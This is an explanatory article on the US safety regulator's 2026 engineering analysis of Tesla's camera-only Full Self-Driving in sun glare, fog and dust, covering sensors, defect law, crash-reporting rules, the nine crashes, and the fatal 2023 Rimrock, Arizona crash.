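# Tesla's camera-only driving system and the 2026 US safety investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

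## What a reader needs to know about the sensors, the software and US defect investigations

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, is investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). It is examining whether FSD fails to detect when sun glare, fog or airborne dust has degraded the car's cameras, and so fails to warn the driver in time. FSD relies on cameras alone, so when they can't see clearly it has no radar or lidar data to use instead, and the driver is the only remaining safeguard. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the current stage of the investigation, NHTSA estimated that about 3.2 million cars have the software.

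NHTSA alleges a defect in the warning system. A finding about the warnings would not settle the separate, larger engineering question of whether a car without radar or lidar can be safe enough.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the amount and colour of light arriving from each direction. The picture shows the colour of a traffic light, the words on a sign and the brake lights of the car in front, but it does not record distances. Software has to infer those from clues such as the apparent size of a vehicle, the point where its wheels meet the road, and how the scene shifts between frames as the camera moves. It then infers speed from how the estimated distance changes over time. Well-trained software can do this accurately, but the estimates depend on the quality of the picture.

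Radar transmits radio waves and uses their echoes to measure an object's distance and relative speed directly. The delay of an echo gives the distance, and the change in its frequency gives the relative speed, by the same effect that lowers the pitch of a siren as an ambulance passes. Ordinary automotive radar measures direction less well. It separates neighbouring objects poorly, and many units cannot measure height, so a bridge overhead and a truck stopped on the road can return similar echoes. Imaging radar, a newer kind, has enough angular resolution, including in height, to tell such objects apart.

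Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A reflection from a car 50 metres away returns in about a third of a millionth of a second. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Most lidars calculate speed by comparing successive scans, though some newer designs measure it directly. An ultrasonic sensor times pulses of sound too high-pitched for people to hear. It works over a few metres, so it helps with parking but is of little use at highway speed.

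Many manufacturers combine several of these sensors and use software to merge the readings into one estimate of the surroundings, which engineers call sensor fusion. This is useful because different sensors tend to fail for different reasons, though how well each copes with bad weather has to be measured. The drawback is that the software needs some rule for what to do when the readings disagree.

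Detecting an object and classifying it are also separate tasks. A radar echo can show that something solid is ahead without showing whether it is a van or a road sign. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which the system detects objects and the greatest distance at which it classifies them, in clear air and in fog, smoke and glare.

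### Full Self-Driving and Level 2

FSD steers, brakes and accelerates. It uses the camera images to identify traffic signals, vehicles, pedestrians and the road, and to plan a path. Tesla first released it to customers as a "Beta" and now sells it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised); the investigation covers both. Despite the name, Tesla tells buyers in a footnote on its website that the system needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

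Regulators classify such systems on a scale from the engineering body SAE, from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives the following definitions. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system can control both at once in some circumstances, but the human driver must remain "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". FSD is a Level 2 system. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some circumstances, and the person must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the level of a driverless taxi, the people inside are passengers as long as the car stays within the conditions its makers designed it for.

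Responsibility for a missed hazard depends on whether a car is Level 2 or Level 3. In a Level 2 car, the driver is always responsible, whether or not an alarm has sounded. A warning might therefore seem optional, since an attentive driver can see the fog too.

A driver can judge how well they can see in low sun, but cannot directly see how well the software is working. A car that has lost track of the vehicle ahead may hold its lane and speed as before, and the first outward sign of trouble may be that it does not brake. At 65 miles per hour the car covers about 29 metres every second, so a warning one second before impact leaves the driver almost no time to act. The driver is the backup in a Level 2 system, so the warning that tells them to step in is a safety component.

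NHTSA reasons similarly in the July letter, writing that the reported circumstances of the crashes under review indicate that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The agency also uses crash data to judge whether manufacturers design adequately for foreseeable misuse, which would include a driver whose attention drifts because the car usually drives well.

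NHTSA's investigation covers only poor-visibility conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

### The legal test, and who applies it

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA and give owners a free repair or other remedy. A defect falls under this rule if it poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety. The risk can come from a vehicle's design or performance as well as its construction, so a part built exactly as intended can still be defective. NHTSA classes driver-assistance systems, including their software, as "motor vehicle equipment" under the Act, so software faults are subject to the same test as mechanical ones.

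Whether a risk is "unreasonable" is largely a matter of judgement. The law allows cars to carry some risk. The test does not depend on whether FSD, averaged over all its miles, crashes less often than human drivers, because a product with a good overall record can still contain a defect that its maker has to fix.

In practice, manufacturers make most recall decisions themselves. In 2019, NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls but needed only 88 formal investigations, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Companies often agreed to recalls after informal discussions. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI), which had a little over 90 staff in 2020, handles formal investigations. If a manufacturer refuses to act, NHTSA can make its own finding of a defect and order a recall, which the company can contest in federal court.

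### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

ODI learns of possible defects from vehicle owners' complaints, manufacturers' regular filings and the press. In 2020, owners were sending it more than 6,000 complaints a month. Since 2021, a Standing General Order has also required named companies, 106 of them in May 2026, to report certain crashes involving driving automation.

The current version of the US crash-reporting order took effect on June 16, 2025. The maker of a Level 2 system must report a crash if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before it and if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. The report is due within five calendar days after the company receives notice of the crash. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. Makers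 and operators of driverless cars must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed and many that cause only property damage.

The 30-second window matters because a driver who grabs the wheel just before a crash may switch the system off. If the order covered only crashes with the software active at impact, such a crash could be mistaken for ordinary human driving.

These reports can help reveal a pattern, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies. Manufacturers do not have to state how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA also cautions in its public guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a company whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes because it learns of more.

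Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained about this in a June 2026 letter to the agency, writing that only Tesla regularly redacts these items (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The redactions affect outside researchers more than NHTSA, which receives the full text. But the written account is where a company would most naturally mention glare or dust, so the public has little means of counting low-visibility crashes.

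The order remains in force in late 2026 because it lasts three years from its issue on April 24, 2025. The Paperwork Reduction Act separately requires NHTSA to get approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the reports, and nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number. OMB had last granted a three-year approval in March 2023, and NHTSA sought another three years in its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a renewal notice that the Federal Register scheduled for May 26, 2026.

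In that notice NHTSA left the order unchanged. It rejected a proposal to exempt Level 2 systems, saying that reports about them had informed numerous investigations. It also declined to add mileage to the order, which it described as an early-warning mechanism. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described further deaths from new filings in the federal records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records.

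### From preliminary evaluation to recall

ODI scores a potential defect on its frequency, its severity and how detectable it is, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*. No fixed number of reports triggers an investigation. If the concern is serious enough, the office usually opens a preliminary evaluation. It sends the manufacturer a list of questions, called an information request, which the company must answer or risk civil penalties. After studying the reply, ODI can close the case or upgrade it, or the case can end in a recall.

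When NHTSA upgrades an investigation, it begins an engineering analysis, a more technical stage with deeper testing and further demands for data. It then either closes the case or seeks a recall. An upgrade shows that the first round of evidence left the agency concerned enough to continue, but it is not a finding that a defect exists.

ODI opened its preliminary evaluation of FSD, PE24031, on October 17, 2024, in response to Standing General Order reports, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, 17 months later, on March 18, 2026. An old, undated set of NHTSA slides lists targets of four months for a preliminary evaluation and twelve for an engineering analysis. The preliminary evaluation exceeded its target by more than a year, though those targets may no longer apply.

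### Recalls by software update

In law, a recall is the formal notice of a defect and the remedy for it. The remedy can be a software update sent over the air, so a recall does not always require a visit to a workshop.

In September 2021, while NHTSA was investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Tesla sent out software that improved the detection of emergency lights in the dark. It did not file a recall notice. NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that a manufacturer must file one if its over-the-air update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk, no more than five working days after it knew or should have known of the defect. The agency asked Tesla to file a notice or give its technical or legal reasons for declining.

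The rule leaves room for dispute because a company can describe the same change as a routine improvement or as the repair of a defect. A recall notice puts the defect on the public record, and NHTSA then monitors how many of the affected cars receive the remedy. With an ordinary update, outsiders may not learn which cars have it or what problem it addressed. NHTSA raised the matter again in its July 2026 letter, requiring Tesla to state, for every change to FSD that may relate to the alleged defect, whether it intends to file a recall and, if not, why.

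## The March 2026 engineering analysis and what it alleges

When NHTSA upgraded the FSD case on March 18, 2026, it published two short summaries, one closing the preliminary evaluation (PE24031) and one opening the engineering analysis (EA26002). They share much of their text, but a few phrases appear in only one, and both differ from the notice that opened the case in October 2024. These differences matter because the wording of the alleged defect determines what Tesla may have to fix.

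### From four crashes to nine

In October 2024, NHTSA had four reports of Teslas that had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and then crashed. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and another injured someone. By March 2026, NHTSA was counting nine crashes, and its estimate of the number of cars covered by the investigation had risen by about a third.

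| | October 2024 | March 2026 (EA26002) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cars with FSD | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Model S and Model X | 2016–2024 | 2016–2026 |
| Model 3 | 2017–2024 | 2017–2026 |
| Model Y | 2020–2024 | 2020–2026 |
| Cybertruck | 2023–2024 | 2023–2026 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| Crashes with injuries | 1 | 2 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |

The models are the same in both columns. NHTSA added two model years, so the extra 793,752 cars probably reflect Tesla's continuing sales. The increase doesn't mean that investigators had found the problem in a different design. The total is an estimate of how many cars have the software, and many of their owners may rarely use it. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA includes any car in which FSD has ever been active, even if the owner has since let a subscription lapse.

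### How NHTSA counted the incidents

Both March summaries contain the same table of incidents, sorted by source. Tesla is the listed source for two of the nine crashes. The other seven are under "Other", a column for Standing General Order reports and press stories. The columns for manufacturers' routine early-warning filings and owners' complaints to ODI contain only zeros. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), a one-page list in the new file, also contains no complaints.

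The lack of complaints offers limited reassurance, because drivers are much less likely to notice that a warning failed to appear than that their car ran a red light, which they can report even if they didn't crash. In its separate investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, the agency had received 62 complaints by December 2025, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

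The injury figures seem inconsistent because they list two crashes that caused injuries but only one injured person. NHTSA may have counted the fatal crash in the injury row as well as the fatality row, which it had not done in 2024, or a second crash may have caused an injury without anyone recording how many people were hurt. The summaries don't explain the difference. Careful news reports can therefore give different figures. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* gave one injury, which is the number of people, while a report that gives two has probably used the number of crashes.

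### The individual crashes

NHTSA lists crash-report numbers for seven of the nine crashes. Each begins with 13781, followed by 7181, 7381, 7767, 7964, 8004, 8977 or 9267. The two crashes that Tesla identified apparently have no report number. This doesn't prove that Tesla broke the reporting rules, because a minor crash may not need a report.

The 2024 Tom's Guide article *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' mode now under federal investigation after fatal crash* gives the month, state and weather for three of the original four crashes. *Tesla Full Self-Driving (FSD) Crashes Investigated After Fatality*, a 2024 article on the CarComplaints website, gives the car model for each report number. Matching the crashes to the report numbers takes some guesswork. The fatal crash happened first but has the highest number of the four, and Tesla did not report it until June 2024, so the numbers seem to follow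 the order of filing. On that assumption, the other three crashes match up as follows.

| Report | Car | Month and place | Conditions | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8004 | 2021 Model Y | November 2023, Rimrock, Arizona | Shortly after 5 p.m., near sunset | A stopped SUV and a pedestrian |
| 7181 (probable match) | 2022 Model 3 | January 2024, California | Dust storm | Another car on a highway |
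| 7381 (probable match) | 2019 Model 3 | March 2024, Virginia | Cloudy | Not given |
| 7767 (probable match) | 2022 Model 3 | May 2024, Ohio | Fog | A stationary object |

The Virginia entry is odd because cloud cover doesn't normally blind a camera. "Cloudy" may describe the general weather that day, and the actual cause of the poor visibility may be in the part of the report that the public can't read.

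The driver's own cameras may have recorded the Ohio crash. In The Independent's *Tesla owner says car in ‘full self-driving mode’ failed to detect*, the owner described approaching a railway crossing in Camden, Ohio, in heavy fog on May 8, 2024. The footage shows the car driving towards a passing freight train without slowing, then swerving at the last second. The owner accepted responsibility and said he might have become complacent. The month, state and weather fit the federal report, though NHTSA has not publicly connected the two incidents.

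NHTSA dates the fatal crash to November 28, 2023, but Arizona's Department of Public Safety put it just after 5 p.m. on November 27, KQED reported. Tesla logs crash times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Just after 5 p.m. in Arizona is just after midnight on November 28 in UTC, so the two dates probably refer to the same moment.

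NHTSA describes the other five crashes only as a group. It plans to analyse six more recent incidents, with report numbers ending in 11937, 13211, 13569, 13633, 13693 and 13788. NHTSA calls these "potentially related" and does not include them in its count of nine crashes.

Tesla's public crash records include the city, month, road type and pre-crash speed, and Electrek has used these details to match some reports to local news stories. But Tesla redacts other details, so outsiders can't tell from the records whether a car gave a warning or had the updated software.

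### What the investigators found

NHTSA wrote that, in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common road conditions that impaired its vision "and/or" did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. The "and/or" covers cases where FSD never detects the degraded image and cases where it does but alerts the driver too late to react. NHTSA does not say how many crashes involved each fault or how many seconds of warning any driver had.

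The agency asked Tesla for those details near the start of the case. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) requested the number of visibility alerts on each drive that ended in a crash, the time between the last alert and the crash, and the speed at impact. It asked Tesla to sort the alerts into three groups: visual, visual with a sound, and "non-driver facing", which are alerts the software produces internally without showing them to the driver. If a car had logged one of these internal alerts well before a crash, the software would have detected the problem without telling the driver.

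Investigators also found additional crashes in Tesla's answers. These happened in similar surroundings, and again the system either missed the poor visibility or warned too late. In each crash, NHTSA wrote, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. That finding connects the poor camera image to the collision. A missing alert might do no harm if FSD could still follow the vehicle ahead through light fog, but in these crashes it was not tracking the vehicle it needed to brake for, and the driver was not warned in time.

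NHTSA makes the finding about the vehicle ahead only for the additional crashes, and does not say how many there were. Some press reports apply it to all nine crashes, but it would not fit the Ohio crash well, because the car there hit a stationary object.

### Tesla's estimate for its own update

Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects degraded camera vision on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla analysed whether the update would have made a difference in the nine crashes. NHTSA wrote that, according to Tesla, it "may have affected" three of them.

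Press accounts have made NHTSA's cautious phrase firmer in both directions. Newsday carried a report that Tesla had told regulators the three crashes would not have occurred. Electrek wrote that even Tesla acknowledged the fix wouldn't have helped in most of the incidents. NHTSA's wording does not fully support either claim. An update could "affect" a crash by alerting the driver two seconds earlier, but the driver might still not brake in time. The estimate is also Tesla's own, and NHTSA has not published the analysis behind it.

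The six remaining crashes are harder to interpret, and the March summaries give no reasons for the estimate. The updated software might still have failed to detect the glare or dust, or might have detected it no sooner than the old version. Either would mean that the update leaves much of the problem in place. Or Tesla might believe that poor visibility had little to do with some of the crashes, so better detection wouldn't have mattered. That would weaken NHTSA's case.

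NHTSA appears to take the less favourable view. In the document opening the engineering analysis, though not in the one closing the preliminary evaluation, it extends its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". Tesla therefore can't end the investigation just by showing that it has replaced the 2021 software. But NHTSA writes on the same page that it does not know when Tesla released the update or which cars have it, so its doubts about the new version may rest mainly on Tesla's own estimate. The six newer incidents could provide more direct evidence if any of the cars involved had the updated software.

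### Crashes that may be missing from the count

Tesla told investigators that limitations in its internal data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes Tesla may therefore have under-reported crashes for parts of the period it asked about. To find the relevant crashes, Tesla has to know both that FSD was on and that something was obscuring the cameras' view. If its records don't label glare or dust consistently, a search for those conditions will miss some cases. If the software failed to detect the glare, the car may not have logged any visibility problem.

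NHTSA has also changed its definition of a relevant crash. In its 2024 letter, it asked about crashes in which FSD was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash and either the car had detected reduced visibility or a consumer had alleged it. By July 2026, NHTSA had shortened the window to 15 seconds but also included crashes in which reduced visibility was identified only in an assessment after the crash. The addition matters because a car with the alleged defect may not have detected the poor visibility at the time.

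NHTSA is separately examining a related problem, late reporting. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit after finding numerous Tesla reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla submitted many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA set out to establish the cause and extent of the delays and whether any earlier crashes were still unreported.

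Other crashes may never reach Tesla's automatic system. In the letter Senator Markey's office published in June 2026, Senators Markey and Blumenthal pointed out that a violent crash can destroy the equipment a car uses to send data. Tesla then has to learn of the crash another way, such as from the owner, the police or a lawsuit. The true number of low-visibility crashes could therefore be higher than nine, though NHTSA's summaries don't indicate by how much.

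### The defect NHTSA alleges

NHTSA has narrowed its allegation since 2024. In its original notice, it described the problem as a failure of the system's "engineering controls" to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In a letter to Tesla a few weeks later, it defined the alleged defect as a failure to fully detect such conditions or respond appropriately to them. Either wording would cover a car that recognised fog but drove into it too fast.

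Since March 2026, NHTSA has alleged a defect in FSD's degradation detection system, which is meant to recognize when the cameras' view is too poor. The agency says that in reduced visibility this system fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. The alleged defect no longer includes the car's steering and braking, although the agency still plans to evaluate how FSD performs in these conditions.

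NHTSA's view of the driver's role has shifted similarly. In 2024, it suspected that drivers did not realise they had to decide whether conditions were suitable for FSD. By July 2026, it was also raising the possibility that drivers didn't know the software was performing poorly. Better instructions could partly solve the first problem, but they can't solve the second.

NHTSA alleges that the cars fail to warn drivers when the sensors have stopped working well. It does not allege that the absence of radar or lidar is a defect, and a car with any set of sensors could fail in the same way. A camera-only car that always detected degraded sensing in time and gave a clear warning would not have this defect, however often it had to hand control back. The investigation also covers cars from as early as 2016, some of which Tesla built with radar before it began dropping the sensor in 2021, and NHTSA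 does not distinguish between those cars and later ones in its allegation.

Even so, both March summaries describe FSD as relying exclusively on cameras, and trace the detection system to mid-2021, when Tesla began to move away from using radar alongside them. In the closing summary, NHTSA says that it reviewed Tesla's move to a "vision-only perception system" and that its findings include information on that system's limitations. It also says the camera-based system's performance "degrades significantly" in glare and airborne obscurants. Neither passage appears in the document that opened the engineering analysis, but NHTSA returns to the subject in the July 2026 letter, which asks how the limitations of a vision-only system relate to the conditions in all nine crashes.

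The link makes engineering sense because radar might detect a vehicle that the cameras missed, and the disagreement could indicate that the cameras were impaired. A camera-only system has to assess image quality largely from the images themselves, and glare can hide the vehicle ahead and make the road look empty. This may make the alleged defect harder for Tesla to fix, but NHTSA has not concluded that Tesla can't fix it with software.

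Electrek called NHTSA's central finding "damning" for Tesla's camera-only approach, but the agency itself has so far said only that incident data "raise concerns".

### What nine crashes can show

Nine is a small number for an investigation of this size. In its engineering analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver-assistance system, NHTSA counted 467 crashes, 13 of them fatal, among about two million cars, according to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls*. The comparison is loose because the Autopilot case was about inattentive drivers in general, while the FSD case is about one group of road conditions.

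A useful crash rate would require the number of miles driven on FSD in glare, fog or dust, and a comparison with people would require their crash rate in the same conditions. NHTSA has published neither figure. Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million cars would not account for how far anyone drove with FSD on. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA asked for the cars' monthly mileage since January 2016, broken down by driving mode. That would improve the estimate, but total FSD miles would still be the wrong denominator because most of them were presumably driven in clear conditions.

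All nine cases that came to NHTSA's attention are crashes, so they also can't be used to estimate what share of dangerous situations the software misses or how often it raises a false alarm. If FSD detected fog correctly on a thousand other drives and the drivers took over safely, none of those drives would be among the nine.

The crashes can show how the system fails. For each one, NHTSA has asked for video, vehicle logs and the record of alerts. An engineer may be able to use these to reconstruct what the cameras captured and when the software reacted. If the same sequence occurs in a dust storm in California and in fog in Ohio, coincidence is a less convincing explanation. A clear, repeated fault of this kind could meet the legal test for a defect.

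Investigators could conclude much less about radar from the same evidence. To show that radar would have prevented one of the crashes, they would need to know that it could have picked out the obstacle in time and that the software would have relied on the reading and braked. The March summaries contain no such analysis.

### Questions about robotaxis and drowsy drivers

A better warning helps only if someone in the car can act on it. This issue came up during the preliminary evaluation, when Tesla was preparing to carry passengers in Austin, Texas, in Model Y cars using a driverless system developed from FSD. In May 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla nine groups of questions about the plan under the same case number, in *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025). It asked which road and weather conditions the software would monitor, which ones staff in the car or at a remote site would monitor, and what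 the car would do when it reached one of its limits.

In its last question, about glare, fog, airborne dust, rain and snow, NHTSA asked whether Tesla would treat a ride that began in poor visibility differently from one that ran into it on the way. A taxi company can refuse to send a car out into fog, but if conditions change during a driverless ride, the software or remote staff must notice. The software would also need a safe way to stop, since an alert on the screen would be of little use to a passenger in the back seat.

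On July 1, soon after the service started, ODI's director wrote to Tesla again, by email, to ask about the size of the fleet, plans for a public launch, and arranging a visit for NHTSA staff to take a ride, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Auto Safety Regulator Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month* (2025). Tesla responded during meetings at the end of the month. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked the agency to treat the entire response as confidential, so no public version exists.

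Later that summer, Topka (2025), the director of ODI, emailed Tesla about a feature for ordinary owners that would recommend FSD to drivers whom the car presumed to be drowsy. Topka was concerned that it would encourage people to use FSD when they were unable to supervise it, and pointed out that Tesla's manuals require an attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Topka also asked whether the feature was connected to Tesla's recent public statements that a coming update would reduce the need for driver attention and that the car would nag drivers less. Tesla had until September 30 to reply in writing or arrange a meeting.

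## The fatal Arizona crash of November 2023

Only one of the nine crashes was fatal. Just after 5 p.m. on November 27, 2023, a red 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged hit a stopped Toyota 4Runner and a 71-year-old woman, Johna Story, on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. Story had gotten out of the 4Runner to help direct traffic around an earlier collision, and she died at the scene. NHTSA and Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 'Full Self-Driving' pedestrian crash* give the date as November 28, probably because it was already past midnight in UTC.

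### The approach to the scene

Two vehicles had collided and were blocking the left lane, according to the Arizona police account in CBS News' *Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system faces probe after pedestrian death*. The 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help with traffic control. An astronomical calculation for Rimrock on that date puts sunset at about 5:17 p.m., so at 5:05 the sun would have been only about two degrees above a level horizon, in the west-southwest. Interstate 17 mostly runs north and south, but a southbound driver on a bend towards the southwest would have been looking almost straight at the sun.

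The Model Y's cameras recorded the approach. Arizona police downloaded the video, and Bloomberg reporters Dana Hull and Craig Trudell published it in June 2025 with a reconstruction of the crash. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Robotaxi Service Begins Next Week In Austin* (2025) describes the sequence. The Model Y travels at a steady 65 mph past many vehicles in the breakdown lane with their hazard lights on. It rounds a bend, and the setting sun blinds the cameras. Someone to the left of the fast lane frantically waves an object to get the driver's attention. The car steers left, then right, and reaches the 4Runner, which is partly in the fast lane with all its doors open, and Story is standing there.

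Carscoops adds that a car in the right lane slows down, although glare hides the road surface. Sherwood News' *Ahead of Tesla’s robotaxi launch, video from a fatal full self-driving accident* also says that the human drivers noticed the signs of trouble and slowed, while the Tesla did not.

These descriptions give the order of events but not the time between them. The speed at impact is also uncertain, because the car approached at 65 mph but may have braked at the very end.

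The driver apologised in a written statement to police and said that everything had happened very fast. The driver wrote that cars had stopped ahead and "by the time I saw them I had no place to go". In the published part of the statement, the driver does not mention an alert.

### Who was steering at the end

Neither the driver nor the police officers mentioned FSD in the police report, Carscoops found. The public evidence that it was on comes from Tesla's crash report to NHTSA. Tesla's report alone does not establish that FSD was still driving at impact, because the order requires a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash.

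Accounts of the video differ on the final swerve. Carscoops attributes it to the driver, while CleanTechnica writes that the Tesla steered. If the driver turned the wheel, they saw the obstruction and reacted too late. If FSD did, the cameras had picked up something despite the glare, so the system detected the obstruction late rather than missing it entirely. The car's logs would probably settle this, but neither Tesla nor NHTSA has published them.

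### How early an alert has to come

An example with illustrative numbers, not measurements from Rimrock, shows how much warning a driver needs. Suppose a car is travelling at 65 mph, or about 29 metres per second, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds after an alert to understand the problem and press the brake. The car covers about 73 metres in that time. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 60 metres. The alert must therefore come about 133 metres before the obstacle, which is 4.6 seconds of travel at 65 mph.

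The same calculation for a lower speed and for a driver who takes five seconds gives the following distances. Rounding makes some totals differ by a metre from the sum of their parts.

| Speed | Driver's delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Warning time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 mph | 2.5 s | 73 m | 60 m | 133 m | 4.6 s |
| 65 mph | 5 s | 145 m | 60 m | 206 m | 7.1 s |
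| 45 mph | 2.5 s | 50 m | 29 m | 79 m | 3.9 s |
| 45 mph | 5 s | 101 m | 29 m | 129 m | 6.4 s |

A slightly late alert is much less useful, because the car stays at full speed until the driver brakes. With three seconds' warning at 65 mph, the quicker driver brakes only for the last 15 metres and hits the obstacle at about 57 mph. With four seconds, the impact speed falls to about 34 mph.

Steering around an obstacle can take less room than stopping, but it requires a clear lane that the driver can see. At Rimrock, the earlier collision had blocked the left lane, people were standing near it, and other traffic was on the right.

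The delay is the least certain number in the example. Someone watching the road will react sooner than someone looking at a phone, and an alert that the driver doesn't understand adds more time. NHTSA's earlier investigation of Autopilot provides some evidence of how late drivers react. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators worked out when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard in 109 frontal crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, which would be enough for the quicker driver in the example to stop from 65 mph.

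Investigators could determine how the Autopilot driver responded in 135 crashes, and in 82 percent of those the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. Because the sample leaves out drivers who avoided a crash by taking over, it can't be used to estimate a typical takeover time. But it does show that drivers may fail to react even when a hazard is in plain view for several seconds. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for all its research on how quickly drivers using FSD react when they have to intervene.

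### The driver's share of the responsibility

Raul Garcia, a spokesman for the Arizona Department of Public Safety, said the crash happened because the sun was in the driver's eyes, so the driver was not charged. But the state's crash record faults the driver for "speed too fast for conditions", according to *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona*, a post on an Arizona cycling-law blog. The post argues that a driver who cannot see has to slow down, citing the state's basic speed law. The two positions are compatible, since police can record a driver's error without bringing a charge.

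There is a good case that the driver should have intervened. The driver of a Level 2 car has to watch the road. A line of vehicles with flashing hazard lights is a reason to slow down even in perfect visibility, and the driver didn't need an alert to notice them.

However, a driver who sees the car hold its speed may assume the software has the situation under control. NHTSA found in its Autopilot investigation that drivers had crashed even though they passed Tesla's attention checks, and concluded that the checks were too weak. On December 12, 2023, two weeks after Story's death, Tesla filed a recall to strengthen them, so the Model Y could not yet have had the stronger checks.

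Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told the Associated Press in a report carried by KQED that the Autopilot investigation had placed responsibility on the driver rather than the car. He said NHTSA was now asking whether the system could detect hazards even when the driver was attentive. Both failures could have contributed to the Rimrock crash, since a driver's mistake doesn't rule out a defect in the warning system.

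### The glare, and what came before it

Glare affected people as well as cameras. Garcia said it had also contributed to the first collision, so at least one human driver had probably failed to cope with the same conditions. Other drivers slowed down or pulled over. The video shows too few cars to compare FSD with human drivers in general, but it shows that people could recognise the danger.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, denied that the sun blinds the cameras and said that in glare and fog the system could see "as well as people can", probably slightly better. Even that level of vision would not have been enough for the Model Y at Rimrock to avoid the crash. The drivers who avoided one slowed down because they had other clues that something was wrong, even if they couldn't see through the glare.

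The video also can't show exactly how much information the driving software received. Musk said Tesla bypasses the processing step that makes an ordinary picture of the sun look washed out, so a saved video may look worse than the data FSD used. However, NHTSA does not know when Tesla introduced this method, and the Model Y may not have had it.

In CleanTechnica's description, the Model Y passes the vehicles with their hazard lights on before it rounds the bend into the sun's glare. If that order is right, the cameras had a reasonable view of a long line of stopped cars, and poor visibility would not explain why FSD kept to 65 mph. The software may have failed to recognise the scene as dangerous, or Tesla may not have designed it to slow down for vehicles on the shoulder. Neither would fall within the defect that NHTSA alleges.

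The alleged defect becomes relevant once the car rounds the bend. NHTSA has not published the alert history for the Rimrock crash, so the public can't tell whether FSD missed the glare or warned too late. Even an instant alert might have come too late, depending on how far the 4Runner was from the point where the sun blinded the cameras. The quicker driver in the example could have stopped if that distance was 133 metres or more, but at 90 metres would still have hit the 4Runner at about 55 mph.

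Software could in principle do better than react instantly to sun glare, because the sun's position is predictable. With a clock and a map, it could calculate that the next bend will point the cameras at the sun, and slow the car or alert the driver beforehand. Dust and fog are much harder to anticipate.

### Whether radar or lidar would have helped

Any answer here is an inference, because NHTSA has not published an analysis of how the crash would have gone with other sensors.

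Sunlight doesn't dazzle radar, and a large metal vehicle such as a 4Runner reflects radio waves well, so a working radar would probably have detected it. Whether the software would have braked is less certain. The 4Runner was stationary, only partly in the lane and close to other stopped vehicles. Ordinary automotive radar might not have distinguished it from them. Engineers also often limit how readily the software brakes for stationary echoes, so that the car doesn't brake for signs and bridges. Imaging radar would have had a better chance of placing the 4Runner in the Tesla's path. Story, standing beside it, would have been harder to detect.

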